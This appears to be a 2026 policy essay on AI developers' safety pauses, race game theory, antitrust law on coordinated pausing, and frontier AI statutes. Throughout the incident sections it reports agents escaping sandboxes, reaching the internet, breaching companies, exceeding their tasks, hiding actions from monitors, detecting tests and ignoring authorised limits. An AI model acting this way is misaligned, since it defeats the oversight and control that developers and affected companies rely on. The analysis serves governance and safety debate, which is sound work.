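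AI developers could easily write a safety case that misses some dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. A safety case written before that trial would have left them out. Reviewers therefore need the time and access to look for dangers that the safety case doesn't consider, and at least one reviewer with the power to reject it should work for a different organization.

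## What the pauses of 2026 stopped, and what continued

A developer whose safeguards fall short can stop work until they improve. OpenAI and Anthropic did this several times in 2026, and each time they stopped some of their work and carried on with the rest. (RL in the table stands for reinforcement learning.)

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Who decided to resume |
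|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Sales of other Claude models | Cybersecurity risks | About four months | Anthropic |
| July–August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The same | Several weeks | OpenAI |
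| From July | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, riskier RL environments, new product features | Other training | Claude's breaches of three companies | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Rollout of GPT-6 Astra | The model overstepped its limits in internal tests | Open-ended | OpenAI |
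| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of a new top model to improve its successors | Safety, security and alignment work | Fear of recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Anthropic |

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was broader than the two-week pause it later announced. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

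Some work stayed on hold for longer than two weeks. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it was prioritizing safety and alignment work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs were also on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

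Construction plans were unaffected. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from the same month, announced that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. A two-week pause was unlikely to change a project that takes years, but OpenAI clearly expected to train much larger models afterwards.

The September halt was shorter and covered more. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI counts 11 days between the start of its pause and 1 October, so the right date is almost certainly 20 September. Around the same time, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, and had found developers' access keys on the Department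 of Education's site.

That halt ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training. Before resuming, it told teams of agents to try to break out of its isolated systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with one another across the barriers, as the agents in July had done. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. It found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this doesn't rule out a more difficult one.

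The exercise also helped other companies. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising it was dangerous, and did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw.

Still, 11 days is a short time for that much repair work. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

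OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Anthropic's summer and winter delays

Anthropic's first halt of this kind followed the breaches it disclosed in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features.

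Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. This was better than setting a fixed date, because work could then have resumed before the repairs were finished. It would have been better still if someone outside Anthropic had judged whether the teams met the criteria.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reports. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company is using the time. Dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable now work on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are making a similar move. Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their parameters harder to steal, and is replacing other companies' software components with its own. It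 has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though that number means little unless we know how many were serious.

Anthropic has also held back finished models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones. The delay to internal deployment got much less attention than the pretraining delay, but after July it may matter just as much, because a model that staff use widely has many more chances to do something nobody intended.

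### What went on sale in the meantime

The companies kept releasing products, so customers would hardly have noticed the pauses. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two halts. A week later, OpenAI (2026) listed GPT-Live 1, a voice model that other companies can build into their products, as generally available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post scathing about the company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a very reliable source.

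These releases don't prove that the pauses had no effect. A model takes months to get from pretraining to customers, so a delay that began in November will mostly affect what Anthropic can sell in 2027.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that withholding a finished model from the public isn't pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The developer can still use the model in its own research. By this standard, Anthropic's hold on Mythos and Meta's delay of Muse protected the public from misuse for some months but did not in themselves slow the race. Halts to training do slow it, and the 14-day wait slows it a little.

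### How much growth a six-week delay forgoes

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27% in six weeks (2^(1.38/4) ≈ 1.27). If a developer's progress stopped for six weeks, its models would handle tasks of about 16 hours on the date they would otherwise have handled 20-hour tasks, and would reach 20 hours six weeks later.

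That is a lot if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, its models can handle tasks about 1.68 times as long as the rival's can, and a six-week delay cuts this to about 1.32 times. If Anthropic were six weeks ahead, the delay would erase its whole lead. The same delay would use up about a fifth of the American lead over Chinese developers, which ChinaTalk puts at six or seven months. By this measure, OpenAI's training halts set it back much less, by a factor of about 1.08 for the two weeks in August and 1.06 for the 11 days in September.

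The calculation assumes that the trend is steady, that a late start to pretraining delays every later stage equally, and that nobody makes up lost time. The last assumption is certainly too strong, since Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research will recover part of the delay. If it recovers half, the factor falls to about 1.13. But the trend could also have sped up, which would raise the factor. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, though by a different measure. If task length at Anthropic now doubled every two months, the factor for a six-week delay would be about 1.6.

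These figures don't measure how much safer the next model will be. That depends on what Anthropic's staff learn and fix before January. Six weeks is only about a ninth of the shortest period of extra research that Amodei thinks could make a large difference.

### What outsiders can check

Most information about these pauses comes from the companies that paused. Victims such as Hugging Face can confirm the incidents, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But no outside body appears to have confirmed when a pause began, what it covered or when it ended.

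Tech Trenches makes this point about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling its shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus can't show what the company achieved during the delay.

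The 14-day wait is harder to check. Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone outside research management will look at which jobs used a new model, or that Anthropic will publish a record of those jobs. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work.

METR's study of Anthropic's progress ran from 12 August to 29 October, too early to cover the delay, but METR's embedded team could confirm when pretraining starts and sample the jobs that used a new model in its first two weeks. Publishing these findings would reveal little that a competitor could use.

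Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's second escape happened less than three weeks later.

### Whether the pauses were restraint or good business

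The companies say the pauses hurt them. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's summer pause was expensive and admirable, but not enough. About half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could detect that it was being tested. OpenAI released it even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its systems but did not settle whether Astra's good behaviour was real.

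A sceptical view is that the pauses cost developers much less than they seem to. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. Training a new model costs billions of dollars, so a developer makes more money by selling what it already has, which is attractive to a company about to go public. A slowdown could also lead to rules that hurt the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models. Minyang Jiang of the lending company Credibly disagrees about the economics, because a company that pulls back falls behind competitors that don't. If Mikhailov is right, customers should stay with a developer when a rival releases a better model. Sales figures from the next few months could show whether they do.

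Anthropic's stock listing adds to the suspicion. The company began trading on 19 November after raising about $81 billion. Its shares dipped below the $83 offering price the following week, then rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that the company profited from announcing its restraint. MSCI, a major index provider, was adding the stock to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so attentive investors already knew about it. The rise still suggests that investors didn't think a six-week delay would do the company much harm.

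We can learn more from what triggered the pauses than from when they happened. After its agents had broken into other companies, OpenAI would have had to repair its systems even if it cared only about lawsuits and customers. Few businesses would want GPT-6.1 Astra if it ignored the limits they set, so withholding it may have been ordinary quality control. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. But the delay is partly meant to protect the new model from theft, which also serves Anthropic's commercial interests because the model will be one of its most valuable assets.

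A harder test comes in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend the delay. An extension after a rival had released a stronger model would be hard to explain as marketing. Outsiders will learn much less if pretraining starts on time, because Anthropic hasn't said what standard it has to meet. Anthropic could still publish that standard before pretraining starts.

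## Whether competing developers can hold one another to a slower pace

Anthropic would find it easier to extend its delay in January if its rivals were waiting too. In June 2026 it said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same in a way it could verify, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. But each developer gains by racing while the others wait, and an agreement to wait may be illegal.

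### Why each developer races

In this example, two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3 for each | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| **A races** | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

If A expects B to slow down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2, though both would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

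*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes rivalry between countries in the same terms. In its model, each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure for as long as the other continues, so both cut alignment work to the minimum they can get away with.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Now suppose a developer that races has probability *q* of being caught and receiving a penalty *F*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *qF* on average, compared with 3 for slowing down, so slowing down is better only if *qF* is greater than 1. The condition is the same if A expects B to race, because A then compares 2 − *qF* with 1. When *qF* is greater than 1, A slows down whatever it expects B to do, so the two developers don't have to trust each other.

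If *q* is 0.25, the penalty *F* must exceed 4, which is everything a developer would get from racing alone. If embedded evaluators raised *q* to 0.5, a penalty just above 2 would be enough. But evaluators might also wrongly accuse a developer that kept its promise. If they do so with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > 1. With *q* at 0.25 and *f* at 0.05, the penalty must exceed 5.

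The White House accord has no penalty, so *F* is currently little more than embarrassment. If one developer cheats, its rivals could still punish it by racing from then on. In the game, A gains one point in the round when it cheats and loses one point in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, A can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) later rounds, so cheating brings no net gain if *w* is at least one half.

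The threat of punishment works well between rivals who expect to compete for decades, but badly if a developer thinks one secret training run could give it a permanent lead, because nobody could then punish it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between countries, says it doesn't solve the case where agreements are repeatedly renewed. Renewal could make agreement easier, but false findings could make it harder.

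### When racing is dangerous for the racer

Many of the people building frontier models doubt the assumption made so far, that racing alone is the best outcome for the developer that does it. Suppose any race, by one developer or both, has a probability *r* of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4 × (1 − *r*), which falls below 3, the payoff when both slow down, once *r* exceeds one quarter. Above that level, a developer that expects its rival to slow down should slow down too, even without a penalty for racing.

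Either slowing down together or racing can then sustain itself. If B races anyway, A gets 1 × (1 − *r*) by slowing down and 2 × (1 − *r*) by racing, so it still prefers to race. The outcome depends on trust, because A should slow down only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than (1 − *r*)/(3*r*). That threshold is two-thirds if the risk of disaster is one in three, and one-third if the risk is one in two.

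Fear can therefore replace some of the trust, but only if developers fear their own models. Felstead suggests that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A developer that puts the risk from its own model at 10% values racing alone at 3.6, so it races. If its rivals are just as confident, they all race, even though each thinks the others are reckless.

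Developers' willingness to slow down also depends on how much they would gain by coming first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which a player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is small, the loser does almost as well as the winner, so neither has much reason to accept extra danger. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Developers that expect the winner to take nearly everything will be much harder to persuade to slow down.

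### A third developer outside the agreement

Suppose A and B slow down while C, which promised nothing, keeps racing. If C overtakes them, A and B get 1 each. If it doesn't, they still get 3 each. If the probability that C overtakes them is *h*, each can expect 3 − 2*h*. If all three race, each gets 2, so the agreement is worthwhile for A and B only if *h* is below one half.

A penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it binds only A and B. They could instead limit the agreement to a short period, or include a clause that releases them if C comes too close. Such a clause gives both of them a reason to exaggerate C's progress, so somebody else should judge that progress. C could easily be Meta rather than a foreign developer, since Zuckerberg has rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

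Formal models often leave out any third competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

### Whether developers should know how close their rivals are

Nobody can punish a breach they don't know about, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, suggests that information can be dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

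The last parameter is enmity, *e*. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that value is above 1.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 1.5. According to the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is:

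- 25% if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability;
- 50% if each knows only its own;
- about 52% if each knows everyone's.

A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' has to choose a level of safety that suits the average case.

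The 25% rises to 70% with five teams instead of two, and falls to zero with half the enmity. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.

This seems to count against publishing measures of progress, which OpenAI has begun to do. But the teams in this model choose once and can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much to compromise on safety. Real developers could also use it to check whether a rival has kept an agreement. Evaluators could reduce the danger by telling rivals whether a developer stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing how close it is to its next advance.

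The more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can respond to each other over time, and examines when they would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between a full pause and a full race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In the pacing pattern the paper describes, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race.

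A leader that follows this pattern loses some or all of its lead, because it must let its rival catch up. The pattern also fails if the firms wait too long before pausing, which is a good argument for starting early. Nothing guarantees that firms will follow it, because a pattern in which both race can persist even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results of a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh. In the model, endless racing is possible when risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder. The last result appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the two models differ in how information is used. Teams in a single race use it to judge how much safety they can sacrifice, whereas firms competing over many rounds can use it to check that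 a rival is still waiting.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the reasons for racing into impatience, the danger each developer imposes on others, and the prize for beating rivals. An agreement can weaken the incentive to race for the prize, but if all the developers are impatient, they could still agree on a pace that is too fast for everyone else.

### Coordinated pausing

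Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for real developers in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
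3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the developers stop. The last column gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in the United States.

| Version | What makes developers stop | Antitrust risk |
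|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because rivals agree to limit what they produce |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one developer's failed test still halts another's work |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for developers that do what the law requires |

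In the game, a voluntary pause leaves *F* very low. A contract raises *F* because a developer could sue a rival for breaking the terms. A mutual auditor mainly raises *q*.

The scheme's great advantage is that nobody has to pause until a test finds something dangerous, so developers can sign up without agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general. But because failing a test means pausing, a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to make them easy. The mutual auditor partly fixes this, but a dangerous model could still pass if it recognises that it is being tested.

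The third step gives a developer that is far behind an incentive to fail a test, because the failure could halt the leader, which would lose more from the pause. Every rival would also learn from news of the failure that the dangerous capability is within reach. And developers would argue over which models are "similar", since a company whose model passed the test will say its design is different.

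### Why American law may forbid an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

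Safety may not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous.

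Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from the developers. He is probably right that a judge would hesitate to condemn a well-monitored pause without a hearing. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can sue too, even if federal officials support the pause.

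A pause needs firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties to work, but each of these also adds to the legal risk by helping to prove that the rivals made an agreement. Developers that watch each other and slow down independently are much safer legally, but such restraint is easier to abandon.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's Grok) and Google. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the executives' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal pact that reduces the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules, according to ETV Bharat's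 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

The case looks weak on the public evidence. Executives who praise the same idea on the same day haven't necessarily agreed to do anything, and the companies went on releasing models that autumn. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. Subscribers would have similar trouble proving that a better chatbot would have existed. A signed agreement with dates in it would make their case far stronger.

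A shared auditor might not remove the danger. The same update compares two cases against casino hotels accused of fixing room prices through shared software. In July, a federal appeals court revived the Atlantic City case, stressing that the hotels allegedly knew their competitors were giving the software private data. Another appeals court had thrown out the Las Vegas case. An auditor that passes one developer's test results to the others would therefore need careful rules about what it shares.

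### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement between AI developers to slow down could do both. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

European law provides a more explicit exception than American law. An agreement can be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used an earlier version of this test to let washing-machine manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings for buyers.

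The Commission was much harsher in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. A pacing agreement among AI developers would aim to protect people other than the buyers and sellers, as the washing-machine agreement did, but it would require rivals to hold back technology, as the carmakers did. Developers would need strong evidence that the delay made their models safer and that nothing less restrictive would have worked.

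European officials seem unlikely to invite such a test. The EU's top competition enforcer said in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Safety standards and limits on output

Developers have much more freedom to agree on how to work safely than on how fast to work. They could agree to test their sandboxes before every cyber evaluation, or to warn one another when agents learn a new way to escape. Each company would still decide when to train and release its models, whereas an agreement not to start pretraining before March would restrict that decision.

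Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes rivals who invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables from rivals who collectively slow down. The law firm notes that existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover these arrangements. Amodei's suggested limits on training computation and on using AI to improve AI belong to the second, legally riskier group.

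Many proposals fall between an ordinary standard and a limit on output. A standard that no developer can meet for a year is in effect a year-long pause. The safeguards OpenAI wants at each capability threshold could work as either, depending on how hard they are to achieve. Such a standard would be easier to defend if outside experts helped write it, any developer could meet it, and a company that met it could proceed immediately.

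Antitrust enforcers have good reason to look closely at agreements like this. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls that was supposed to protect the public. It alleged that the companies had used the programme to delay installing the controls and to avoid competing on cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

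### What officials have said about an exemption

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver.

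Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said officials were considering updating 2014 guidance that allows companies to share information about cyber threats, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one by 17 September. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

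OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says his company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. That doesn't really contradict Amodei, because talking about safety carries far less legal risk than agreeing on a pace. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, likewise says the law doesn't forbid legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

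A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, the senators' bill would help developers warn one another about an incident like July's, but it wouldn't let them agree to slow down.

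### What would make an agreement lawful

The competition experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted official guidance instead. The United States has had little such guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can still request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan.

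Developers could use such a letter to find out what officials would allow. They could submit a safety standard, along with a rule that anyone who fails it must wait, and publish the answer. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue them after a favourable letter, though a court might find the letter's reasoning persuasive. The letter also couldn't change the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case.

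Congress could protect developers from all of these plaintiffs by exempting their agreements from antitrust law. To avoid protecting ordinary cartels, it could require an agency to approve each agreement, publish its terms and set an end date. The exemption should also exclude any discussion of prices or customers. As a precedent, the US government used a Korean War-era law in 2020 to give medical suppliers an antitrust defence while they coordinated under official supervision during the pandemic. An exemption would allow an agreement but not require one, so the developers would still have to want one, and Meta could still stay out.

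Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, although in June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. A developer that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The law could also add the penalty missing from the game, and Meta couldn't opt out of it.

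## What national and regional law can compel

A law that made every developer stop at a dangerous capability threshold would avoid the antitrust problem, but no American legislature has passed one. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union can also order a model off its market.

| Law and starting date | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Power to stop training or release |
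|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release: the Commission can restrict or recall a model. Training: no express power |
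| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None on safety grounds |
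| Illinois SB 315 (1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Outside auditors, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | As in New York | None on safety grounds |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

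Legislators made the first two laws weaker than earlier versions. An early draft of SB 53 required outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought would give the number of AI auditors time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

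New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't address the model's safety. A developer that files it and pays its share of the state's costs can operate the model.

### How a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, model weight security and the risks of internal use. If the developer releases a model without a safeguard its framework requires, it breaks the law and the attorney general can sue, whereas before 2026 it would have faced little more than bad press.

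In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI's reading may be right.

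The main weakness of these laws is that they prescribe the subjects a framework must cover but not what a developer must promise on each. A developer has to describe its thresholds, for example, but can set them as high as it likes. The laws also make precise promises riskier, so lawyers will prefer qualified ones. It is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than one it qualified with "as appropriate".

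A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare versions and criticise the reasons, but this would not stop a company from withdrawing a pledge to pause when the pledge became inconvenient.

### Anthropic's two documents

Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Anthropic will write "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'". Anthropic does have two documents. It announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

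Anthropic was open about this, so the rest of Mowshowitz's charge needs evidence that staff follow one document and neglect the other. METR's embedded team is well placed to look for that evidence.

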